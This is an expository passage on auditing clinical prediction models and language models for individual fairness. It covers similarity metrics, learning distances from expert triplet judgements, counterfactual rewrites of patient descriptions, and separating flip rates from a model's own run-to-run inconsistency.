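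Results depend heavily on which variables define similarity. The researchers calculated the average difference in predictions between similar patients, regardless of group, using several sets of variables. The full clinical set consistently gave smaller differences than narrower sets, such as age, body mass index and the illness score. This makes sense because, of two 75-year-olds with the same body mass index and illness score, one may have had a hand operation and the other a hip fracture repair. Their predicted risks of delirium should differ, but under the narrow set that difference counts as inconsistency.

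But more variables are not always better. If the metric includes every input to the model, close matches will usually have similar predictions because the model received similar numbers. A hospital should therefore fix the variables before seeing the results, as it should the embedding model, and give a clinical reason for each variable.

The cosine can also make a patient who is slightly older and sicker than average look too much like a very old, very sick one. The researchers standardised the variables, which normally means expressing each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Consider only age and the illness score, and suppose one patient is half a standard deviation above average on both, while another is three standard deviations above on both. Their lists are (0.5, 0.5) and (3, 3), which point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the distance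 is 0. The other variables will usually add some distance, but it can still be too small.

To validate the tool, Xu and colleagues trained new models on two well-known datasets, one about reoffending and one about income. The MPPD was highest for African American defendants and for women, the groups that earlier work had found to be at a disadvantage. This shows that the tool can detect a difference where researchers expect one, but not how often it would wrongly flag a fair model. They also don't give confidence intervals for the gaps, an omission that matters most for small groups such as the roughly 30 Native American patients in the test data.

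EquiLense takes little computing power and needs neither retraining nor new labels. Because it compares recorded variables, it cannot match "no diabetes" with "diabetes" just because the phrases look alike, although a program that extracts variables from notes can still make that error. Unequal recording remains a problem because the illness score counts only diagnoses in the record, and 36% of the patients had no pain score. The researchers gave those patients the median recorded score, 1 out of 10, so someone whose pain nobody recorded is treated as having hardly any pain.

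### Weights from a prediction model

When cosine similarity is computed on standardised variables, nobody chooses how much each variable counts. Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues (2026) did choose weights in *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, a study of back surgery in Norway. To inform a patient considering an operation, their system finds the 50 most similar earlier patients and reports their disability and pain a year after surgery.

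They used a weighted Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between two patients one variable at a time:

d(x, y) = Σ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|.

Here xₖ and yₖ are the two patients' standardised values for variable k, and wₖ is its weight. Unlike a cosine, this distance grows as the patients' values move apart, so the slightly ill and very ill patients in the earlier example would no longer count as identical. The weights came from a model that predicts disability after surgery, with more weight given to variables that contributed more to its predictions.

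The researchers also required each match to be of the same sex, within five years of age and within five points on the 100-point disability score before surgery. Even so, the system found 50 matches for 97% of the test patients. Surgeons and computer scientists chose the number of matches together. Surgeons reviewed the candidate variables for clinical relevance, and a lawyer reviewed them for legality.

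The weights differ between the two conditions in the study:

| Variable | Weight for a slipped disc | Weight for a narrowed spinal canal |
|---|---|---|
| Disability before surgery | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Duration of leg pain | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Anxiety | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Work status | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Education | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Body mass index | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Muscle weakness | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Separate weights are an advantage over a single embedding distance, but some would be hard to defend in a fairness test. For a slipped disc, a difference of one education level is about one standard deviation, so it adds about 1.0 to the distance. A five-point difference in disability, the most the limits allow, adds only about 0.8. Education may help predict recovery, but a metric that counts it allows a model to treat two people with equally bad backs differently because one left school earlier.

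Muscle weakness has a weight of zero, although severe weakness can be a reason to operate quickly. The study excluded emergency operations, and the registry had no value for weakness in at least 85% of cases. The researchers counted those cases as normal. The model therefore had little data from which to learn that weakness matters. Weights based on prediction depend on what the data contain, so they may not match what a surgeon would consider important.

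Joakimsen and colleagues built the distance to retrieve outcomes and assessed fairness separately, by comparing the prediction model's errors across groups. They also checked whether patients from different groups had equally close matches. Match distances were similar across sex, education and native language, but somewhat larger for younger patients with a narrowed spinal canal. A fairness audit could use the same check, because a group with only distant matches gets a weaker test.

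But close matches don't guarantee accurate predictions. Among patients with a narrowed spinal canal, the prediction model's average error was −4.3 points for those whose native language was not Norwegian and 0.3 for native speakers. The model consistently underestimated the non-native speakers' improvement. The researchers still called it fair, because the gap was smaller than the measurement error of about six points. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because averaging over a group largely cancels out random measurement errors but not a consistent underestimate.

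Like the EquiLense metric, this distance avoids errors of wording and takes little work to compute once a registry exists. Its weights come from a predictive model, so it keeps any bias in the outcomes that model was trained on. It also runs into Eva's regress, because the model itself needs checking.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Experts could supply the weights indirectly, by comparing patients. Most methods for learning from such comparisons use the Mahalanobis distance:

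d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)].

The term x − y lists the differences between two patients, and K is a table of weights with one row and one column for each variable. With only two variables, whose differences are a and b, the formula becomes

d² = K₁₁a² + 2K₁₂ab + K₂₂b².

K₁₁ and K₂₂ weight the two variables, and K₁₂ determines whether their differences reinforce or offset each other. Suppose a is the difference in blood pressure and b is the difference in the dose of a drug that raises it, both in suitable units. If K₁₁ and K₂₂ are 1 and K₁₂ is −1, then d² = (a − b)².

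Now compare two patients with a third. The first has a blood pressure one unit higher than the third's and takes one unit more of the drug, so the distance between them is 0. This is reasonable, because the drug may account for the higher pressure. The second also has a blood pressure one unit higher than the third's but takes one unit less of the drug. This patient is probably healthier than the third, and the distance between them is 2. A weighted Manhattan distance cannot distinguish these two cases, because it adds the same amount whether the dose is one unit higher or lower.

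The Mahalanobis distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but it depends only on the differences between patients' values, so a rise in creatinine from 0.9 to 1.9 mg/dL counts the same as a rise from 4.0 to 5.0. The first may mark the start of kidney failure, while the second may change little. The distance also still counts differences in an earlier scan after both patients have had a biopsy, unless someone builds a variable to prevent this.

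### Learning from triplet questions

Few clinicians could fill in K directly, or say whether two patients are 0.2 or 0.3 apart. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (May 2026), Olson, Deng and colleagues describe a method that instead learns K from triplet questions of the form "is patient i more like patient j or patient k?", without asking for numbers. By their account, an earlier method by Ilvento needed some numerical distances as well as triplet answers, and assumed that experts never made mistakes in the triplets.

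The new method allows for mistakes through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the outcomes of contests. The probability that an expert says k is closer to i is

P(k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = d²(i, j) − d²(i, k).

If j and k are equally far from i, g is 0 and the expert picks each half the time. If the squared distances are 4 to j and 3 to k, the expert picks k 73% of the time. If they are 4 and 1, the expert picks k 95% of the time.

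The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts answer a random sample of the possible triplet questions.
2. For each patient i, a program treats the other patients as players in a tournament, in which j beats k if an expert judged j to be further from i. A ranking algorithm converts the wins into rough squared distances, which are correct except for an unknown constant.
3. The program removes the constants and calculates a first estimate of K from the distances.
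4. It then adjusts K in small steps, a process called gradient descent, to make the experts' actual answers as probable as possible.

The last step minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−yg)) over all the questions, where y is 1 if the expert chose k and −1 if the expert chose j. From a poor starting point, the minimisation might converge slowly or not reach the right answer. The second and third steps provide a starting point near the true K, from which the researchers prove it converges quickly.

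By their main theorem, the error in K after T adjustments with n patients is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n. Further adjustments soon stop helping, and the remaining error shrinks as the number of patients grows. The proof assumes that experts answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, and that only a few combinations of variables matter.

Olson and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers instead of asking experts. They generated a "true" metric at random and checked whether the method recovered it. The data included artificial records and real datasets on employment, credit cards and diabetes. In every case, the estimate quickly approached the true metric.

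They also trained models to be fair under the learned metric and measured the models' fairness under the true one. For one measure, they made small changes to each person's data to increase the model's error, and compared the error before and after. The results under the two metrics differed by less than 1% on the five datasets in the main text, including the one on diabetes.

The original Lipschitz condition gave less consistent results. For this test, the researchers found the largest ratio between a difference in predictions and the corresponding distance:

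| Dataset | Largest ratio, learned metric | Largest ratio, true metric |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| Credit cards | 2.47 | 0.95 |
| One artificial dataset | 13.6 | 26.1 |

On the artificial dataset, the worst violation was almost twice as bad as it appeared under the learned metric. The researchers explain that the worst violation is an unstable measure because it depends on a single pair, often one with a tiny distance. That is a fair reason to prefer an average when comparing models. But a patient's complaint also concerns a single pair, so a learned metric that works well on average may still be wrong about that patient.

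### What the questions cost

The simulations used far more answers than a hospital could collect. The one with artificial data had 120 people and included each possible triplet with probability one half. That makes about 421,000 questions, even if swapping j and k doesn't count as a new question. At ten seconds each, they would take experts almost 1,200 hours. Fewer might be enough, particularly if a program chose the most informative ones, but these experiments don't show how few.

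Applying the method directly to text embeddings would be even harder. The theory either treats the number of variables as fixed or requires the number of patients to grow faster than the fourth power of the number of variables. For an embedding with 1,000 entries, that fourth power is a trillion. The tests used only 20 variables, which for the real datasets were summaries of the original ones. A hospital would probably have to compress its embeddings similarly, which might discard information about an allergy or a negation before any expert's answers could give it weight.

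Scale is also a problem, because experts who answer more consistently produce larger distances in the Bradley-Terry model. If g is 1, they choose k 73% of the time. Doubling every distance raises g to 4, and they then choose k 98% of the time. A more consistent panel could therefore produce distances twice as large, and the Lipschitz condition would then allow twice as much difference in treatment. The experts' answers show which patients are closer, but someone still has to decide how much difference in risk each distance should permit.

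If clinicians answer with a particular decision in mind and the variables record the facts that matter, a metric learned from their answers can correct pairs of patients that were wrongly placed close together or far apart. The learned metric also reproduces any bias the clinicians share. The theorem guarantees that the method recovers the metric behind the experts' answers, whether or not that metric is fair.

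### Earlier ways to learn a metric

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods that start from embeddings. Both assume that someone can identify items that deserve the same treatment. The first finds the main directions in which such items differ and makes the metric ignore those directions. The second learns a Mahalanobis distance from pairs that people have marked as comparable or not comparable.

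They tested both methods on word embeddings, using 1,200 popular baby names as comparable items. In ordinary embeddings, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. The first method, at its best setting, and the second method each removed five of seven such unwanted associations. Both kept harmless ones, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. Names suit this approach because nearly everyone agrees that a name shouldn't affect a decision. Finding a set of patients who differ only in irrelevant ways is much harder. If some are sicker than others, the first method may teach the metric to ignore severity.

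In another experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues called a man and a woman comparable if both earned more than $50,000 a year or both earned less. This needs no human judges, but it builds past inequality into the metric. The medical equivalent would be to call two patients comparable because their care cost the same, which would repeat the error that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, ask people only which individuals are equally deserving. They connect those individuals in a graph and learn new coordinates that keep connected individuals close together, as well as individuals with similar data. The graph can be sparse, because people need to judge only a sample of the training data.

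Where evaluators may be biased against a group, Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking each group separately and connecting people at the same relative position, such as the top 10% of each group. This avoids direct comparisons between groups, but it assumes the groups have equal needs. Suppose 30 of 100 Black patients and 10 of 100 white patients need extra nursing. The method would connect the Black patients ranked 11th to 30th, who need extra nursing, with white patients who don't. A model that treated connected patients alike would give too little care to these Black patients or too much to the white patients connected to them.

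In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) generated pairs of sentences that differed in the group they mentioned, and asked crowdworkers whether a filter for toxic comments should treat the two alike. They used the answers to learn which other pairs should be treated alike.

### Whose judgements, and how far do they agree?

None of these studies asked clinicians to compare patients, so they don't show how much clinicians would agree. A criminal justice study suggests one reason they might not. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely each of 200 real defendants was to reoffend within two years, and to say whether they would grant bail.

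| Juror's rating of the chance of reoffending | Average share granted bail | Range across jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% to 100% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 84.7% | 50% to 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% to 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% to 76.5% |

One juror granted bail to more than three-quarters of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while at least one other granted it to none. Doctors could likewise agree that two patients have the same risk of sepsis but disagree about who needs intensive care. A hospital should therefore ask clinicians about risk if it tests risk scores, and about treatment if it tests treatment decisions.

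The researchers used the ratings to learn Mahalanobis distances. A person rated 2 should be closer to someone rated 3 than to someone rated 5, so ratings of individuals can replace a large number of triplet questions. The 200 assessments took about 71 minutes per participant. Hospitals already have similar ratings, such as the urgency scores that nurses give patients on arrival. But a rating doesn't record the reason for it. A patient with sepsis and a patient with a heart attack may both score 5 for urgency but need different drugs.

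Learning improved the metric only modestly in one test, which used scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Euclidean distance got 31% to 40% of the comparisons wrong, depending on how different the scores had to be, while the better of two learned metrics got 29% to 38% wrong. On the jurors' own ratings, the learned metrics ordered comparisons clearly better than Euclidean distance did.

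Pooling answers can also hide disagreement. Suppose half of a panel thinks age should count and picks patient j 95% of the time, while the other half thinks it shouldn't and picks k 95% of the time. Together they pick each patient half the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model j and k are equally far from patient i, which almost nobody on the panel believes. Learning a separate metric for each half would reveal the disagreement, and the hospital could then report whether a model passes under both.

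Adding more clinicians would reduce random errors but, as Fleisher objects, would not reduce the implicit biases they share. A hospital could ask some questions twice, changing the patient's race or insurance status the second time, to see whether the answers change. It could also include patients on the panel, since they may notice differences in pain, cost or daily life that clinicians overlook.

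### Shortlisting with embeddings and deciding with checks

A hospital could still use an embedding to shortlist pairs of patients who may be alike, then make the final decision using explicit checks on the facts that matter. For an antibiotic, the checks might compare allergies, infections, kidney function and the dates of test results.

Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) combine embeddings with explicit checks for a different purpose in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*. Their system looks for errors in language-model summaries of hospital records. It splits the summary and the record into short propositions and compares them using cosine similarity and rules for negation, numbers, time and logical implication. The checking uses no language model, so users can trace how the system reached a verdict.

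The cosine in this system helps determine the verdict as well as find candidates, so it only partly resembles a shortlist. On 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries, 89% of the checker's positive verdicts were correct (precision 0.89), and it found 82% of the actual positives (recall 0.82). These are promising results for rules that people can inspect, but they come from comparing a summary with the same patient's record. Comparing two patients is harder, because most differences between them are real and the checker must also identify which ones matter.

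Small error rates add up over a whole note. The summaries contained about 36 propositions each. If a checker were right about 95% of propositions and its errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake in 84% of summaries of that length. Checking only the few facts relevant to the decision would reduce this problem and give clinicians a list short enough to review.

The embedding could find each patient's 50 nearest neighbours. For the 1,273 MedQA cases, this would leave at most 63,650 pairs, which GREEN, the slow but more accurate report-comparison model, could process in about two days instead of 26. The program would then apply the rule d = max(c, w) to each pair, so a penicillin allergy could still override everything else.

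This design can remove pairs that the embedding places too close together, including those caused by negation, if the checks extract the facts correctly, but it cannot recover pairs placed too far apart, because they never reach the shortlist. If the embedding separates "CHF" from "congestive heart failure", two patients with the same disease may never be compared. Differences in how staff write about Black and white patients could also push equally ill people apart. The shortlist would then contain too few of the pairs most needed to test for racial discrimination, and the checks could not reveal the gap.

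One remedy is to search each group separately. For every Black patient, for example, the program could find the 25 nearest Black patients and the 25 nearest white patients, then do the same for every white patient. A second search based on diagnosis codes could add patients whose notes use different words. Clinicians could also review a random sample of pairs that share a diagnosis but fall outside the shortlist, to estimate how many similar patients the embedding missed.

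## Can fairness be tested by rewriting one patient's description?

Comparing two real patients requires a metric that can weigh every difference between them. A tester can avoid most of that work by taking one patient's description and changing a single detail that should not affect the decision, while keeping every clinical fact the same. The original and the rewritten version are called a counterfactual pair. In a sepsis case, for example, one version might include "privately insured" and the other "uninsured", with the same temperature, blood pressure and blood results in both.

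The tester then sets the distance between the two versions to 0. Under the Lipschitz condition, the model must give both versions exactly the same probability of an alert, whatever the scale of the metric, because 0 multiplied by any number is 0. An embedding model would usually place the versions slightly apart, which would permit a small difference in treatment.

Testing fairness by rewriting one patient's description still requires someone to judge that insurance is irrelevant to diagnosing sepsis, but nobody has to decide how similar a 41-year-old with a penicillin allergy is to a 72-year-old with heart failure. People may find it easier to agree about a single detail. In the child welfare study by Cheng and colleagues, most participants wanted equal priority for two cases that differed only in the family's race.

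The wording of the change can affect the result. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares each case without any social details to the same case with one added phrase, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the need for an interpreter or just the extra words. Comparing two phrases of equal length, such as "full English" and "limited English", helps rule out the second cause.

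Names cause a similar problem. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changes a patient's gender and first name together in its main test. It also tests each change separately, turning "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", or replacing Keisha with Aaliyah, from the same list of Black women's names. If changing only the name often changes the model's urgency rating, a different rating after changing both may have nothing to do with gender.

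### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined a more demanding criterion. It covers everything else that would have been different if the patient had belonged to another group. A patient of another race might have lived in another neighbourhood, seen a doctor sooner and had more diagnoses on record. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every alternative group a′,

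P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the sensitive attribute, X is the rest of the record, and U stands for background factors not in the record. The notation A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and updating whatever depends on it. The calculation has three steps: infer U from the patient's actual record, change the attribute, then work out what the record and the prediction would have been.

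Suppose poor access to care leaves exactly one condition unrecorded for every Black patient. Let U be the number of conditions a patient really has, and let A be 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a white one, so that the number of recorded conditions is X = U − A. A Black patient with three recorded conditions really has four, and the record would list all four if the patient had been white. The table compares two ways of scoring this patient's need:

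| Score | Actual patient | Only the race label changed | Patient had been white all along |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (recorded conditions) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| X + A (corrected for the missing condition) | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The first score passes a test that changes only the label but isn't counterfactually fair, while the corrected score is counterfactually fair but fails that test. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurance example, in which people of a certain race and aggressive drivers both prefer red cars, but people of that race have no more accidents than those of any other. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges people of that race, and can correct this by considering race as well as the car's colour.

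The correction in the medical example works only because we know how many conditions go unrecorded. With real records, someone has to supply a causal model, and many different models fit the same data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable generally couldn't show which model is right. Their simplest option is to use only facts that the attribute doesn't influence, but they expect few such facts to exist. In a health record, race can influence the diagnoses, the drug doses and even a nurse's choice of words.

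"Counterfactual Fairness" includes an example that predicts first-year grades at law school. The paper assumes that race and sex affect all the observed scores, so it infers an unobserved variable, "knowledge", and bases the predictions on that. The typical prediction error rose from 0.87 to 0.93. For a free-text note, the causal model would also have to predict how the whole note would have read if the patient's race or sex had been different.

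According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), anyone who applies the criterion must first decide which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. The criterion therefore still requires a way to judge similarity, but between worlds instead of patients.

Rewriting a label avoids these problems because it tests something narrower. Kusner and colleagues write that experiments that randomise the names on job applications change one aspect of race, such as "race perception". Counterfactual pairs similarly test whether a model's output changes when the patient's stated group changes. A hospital can run this test without a causal model.

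### Social labels in emergency cases

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, presenting each case with 32 different patient backgrounds. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations and compared them with physicians' judgements and with each model's own answers to the same case with no background given (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025).

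Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labeled as high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labeled as low- or middle-income. These differences remained after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons.

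Models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. A model that recommends these assessments too often for everyone would also have a high ratio, so isolating the label's effect requires a comparison with the same case without the label.

Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, used a similar design for a single complaint. They wrote 100 synthetic emergency cases and tested each in a neutral version and with 33 different labels. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about each version, ten times each, for a total of 100 × 34 × 12 × 5 × 10 = 2,040,000 responses. The table gives the largest reported changes from the neutral version, and one smaller change in brain imaging:

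| Label | Recommendation | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black transgender woman | Mental health referral | −12.2 (−14.0 to −10.3) |
| Black and homeless | Mental health referral | −9.1 (−11.0 to −7.3) |
| Homeless | Mental health referral | −7.7 (−9.5 to −5.9) |
| Low income | Brain imaging | +4.0 (2.1 to 5.8) |

Several of these effects are the opposite of those in the Mount Sinai study, where labels such as "Black" and "homeless" made mental health evaluations more likely and low income made advanced scans less likely. The studies used different models and cases, so the results don't contradict each other, but a hospital can't assume that a bias it finds for one complaint will run in the same direction for another. The direction also doesn't show which version of the description led to better care. A mental health referral may help a dizzy patient,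 or it may mean that the model has dismissed a physical cause.

The differences shrank when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that models rely on the label more when the clinical facts leave the answer open. An audit that uses only textbook cases could therefore miss much of the problem. The two million responses give precise averages, but only for these 100 cases.

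### Changing how patients write

Patients' messages also differ in tone, spelling and layout. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences affect the medical advice that language models give. They made nine changes to each of 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, then gave the results to four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3. A smaller language model recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, see a clinician or get a test or other resource.

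The researchers sampled each answer three times and measured how often the advice changed when the text stayed the same. The figures below show how much more often the advice about managing at home changed after the rewrite, and how much more often the model wrongly moved a patient to home care.

| Change to the text | Extra changes in advice (percentage points) | Extra wrong moves to home care (percentage points) |
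|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the models' advice about as often as adding typing errors did. A tester who tried only the gender swap might have concluded that the models were reacting to gender, when much of the effect could be sensitivity to any change in the text. Demographic tests therefore also need to measure how often the advice changes after an irrelevant edit, such as adding typing errors.

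This sensitivity can still do harm. Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these cases stayed about the same after the changes, even though the models told more patients who needed care to stay at home. The errors were also uneven across groups. After the researchers added extra spaces, for instance, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. The same formatting fault can therefore harm one group more than another even when the words identifying the group stay the same.

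The models in this study are now old, and a language model wrote some of the changes, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems or to real patients' writing.

### When a model disagrees with itself

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the model's decision differs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists several such audits. In one, adding demographic phrases changed 20.3% of six models' answers to MedQA questions. In another, swapping gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of five models' decisions about emergency cases.

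These rates are hard to interpret because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same text. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used a test program called FairMedAgent to have a model work through 16 synthetic cases step by step, from judging urgency to prescribing drugs and writing up the visit. They ran each unchanged case ten times and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

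The answers of the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, disagreed with each other in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Subtracting 8.7 percentage points from another audit's 20.3% therefore wouldn't correct it. Each audit has to measure this disagreement for its own model and decisions.

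Suppose a model admits the privately insured version of a patient to hospital with probability p and the uninsured version with probability q. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each version gives different decisions with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Here are three invented cases:

| p, privately insured | q, uninsured | Self-disagreement, insured version | Self-disagreement, uninsured version | Flip rate between versions |
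|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

In the first case, insurance has no effect, yet the decision flips 42% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, in general, the flip rate equals the average of the two self-disagreement rates plus (q − p)². In the second case, a gap of 10 percentage points in admissions therefore adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. This makes a flip rate close to the self-disagreement rate poor evidence that a model is fair.

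The last row has a gap of 40 percentage points, but a tester who measured self-disagreement only on the insured version would get 0.50, the same as the flip rate, and might conclude that insurance made no difference. Averaging self-disagreement over both versions gives 0.34, which is below the flip rate and reveals the effect.

Counting the flips in each direction works better. In 1,000 pairs like the second case, the model would admit only the uninsured version in about 280 and only the insured version in about 180. The difference is 100 pairs out of 1,000, which matches the 10-point gap. The McNemar test checks whether this imbalance is larger than chance would produce, and it needs only one run of each version per case. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, it detected a 10-point shift in 94% of audits with 300 cases, but in only 15% of audits with 50. When the label raised the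 probability for half the patients and lowered it for the other half, the test detected the effect in 5% of audits with 300 cases, because the shifts cancelled out.

Individual fairness also forbids those opposing shifts, so the tester needs many runs for each patient to find them. The Lipschitz condition compares probabilities, so a single changed answer doesn't prove a breach. With ten runs of each version, the estimated gap in the second case would have a margin of error of about 42 percentage points, and with 200 runs of each, it would still be about 9. The tester also has to decide how large a gap must be to matter, which brings back a little of the problem of scale.

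A small trial by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how easily noise can look like bias. They had a model make six decisions on each of four cases. When they changed the description from the reference patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, 6 of the 24 decisions changed, but 5 of the 24 also changed when they ran the reference description again. They later found that the reference version had used a differently worded prompt when the model prescribed drugs, so even the count of 5 is unreliable, and they drew no conclusion about bias.

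Reducing the randomness helps, but it can change what the audit tests. At temperature 0, where a model picks the most probable next word, three of four models run on the researchers' own computer gave the same answer each time a prompt was repeated. A model on a company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. If a hospital uses a higher temperature, testing at 0 would exaggerate some effects and hide others. At temperature 0, a label that moves the probability of admission from 0.49 to 0.51 would flip the decision every time, while one that moves it from 0.10 to 0.40 would never flip it.

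The dizziness results are average shifts in a particular direction over ten runs of each version, so inconsistency between a model's runs doesn't explain them. Gourabathina and colleagues also allowed for this inconsistency by comparing their results with repeated answers to the original text. The Mount Sinai researchers re-ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. That supports their averages, but individual decisions may still have varied. For example, a model could order scans for 30 of 100 patients in every run but choose a different 30 each time.

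### When the detail matters after all

The two versions of a patient's description should be at distance 0 only if the changed detail is irrelevant to the decision, and race, sex and age are relevant to some decisions. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore left out cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which reduced their 100 cancer cases to 61. Social labels can also be relevant. A homeless patient may need a hospital bed for an illness that someone else could recover from at home, so a higher admission rate for the version that mentions homelessness could be good care.

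Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with this by listing in advance which differences a clinician could defend, and in which direction. They accept earlier follow-up and more referrals for patients with limited English, but not later follow-up or fewer referrals. They accept no differences in pain treatment based on insurance. They wrote the list themselves, and clinicians have not yet confirmed it.

Changing a message's tone can also change the facts. In one message that Gourabathina and colleagues used, a cancer patient reports a rash and asks whether the treatment caused it. In the uncertain version, the patient only thinks there is a rash and adds "I'm not sure." A careful doctor might well respond differently to the two versions.

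A model can also pass this test by ignoring the patient's description. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separately tests whether a model keeps its answer stable when only a demographic label changes and whether it changes its answer correctly when a clinical fact changes. A model that prescribed penicillin to every version of every patient would do perfectly on the first test but could kill Nora, who is allergic to it. An audit should therefore include pairs like Nora and Nell, in which one changed fact has to change the decision.

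### Labels and real notes

Clinicians rarely state a patient's group explicitly in their notes. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that real records reveal it through names, postcodes and writing style, and that these may affect a model's output even when an explicit label does not. If changing "Black" to "white" has no effect on a model's advice, the remaining clues, like those Adam and colleagues found in nursing notes, may still affect it.

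*The Medium is the Message* removed the gender markers from the texts and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The models' advice still differed between the patients they guessed were men and those they guessed were women. Deleting or swapping gender markers had not removed everything that the models associated with gender.

A tester could rewrite the whole note to include such clues, but it would then be harder to justify setting the distance between the two versions to 0. Replacing one word doesn't change the clinical facts. Rewriting a Black patient's note as a nurse might have written it for a white patient could mean adding a mention of bruises, changing "refused" to "declined" and making the note longer, and some of those changes carry medical information. A more realistic rewrite therefore requires the tester to know more about which differences between notes are clinical.

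### Two different patients

However well a tester designs the pairs, each pair compares a patient only with another version of the same patient. If a model recommends too little pain relief for both versions of one woman's description and the right amount for both versions of another's, both pairs pass, even if the two women are equally ill and deserve the same care.

The cost-based model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so it would have passed a test that changed a patient's recorded race and checked whether the score changed. Finding its bias required comparing different people, as EquiLense does when it matches real patients.
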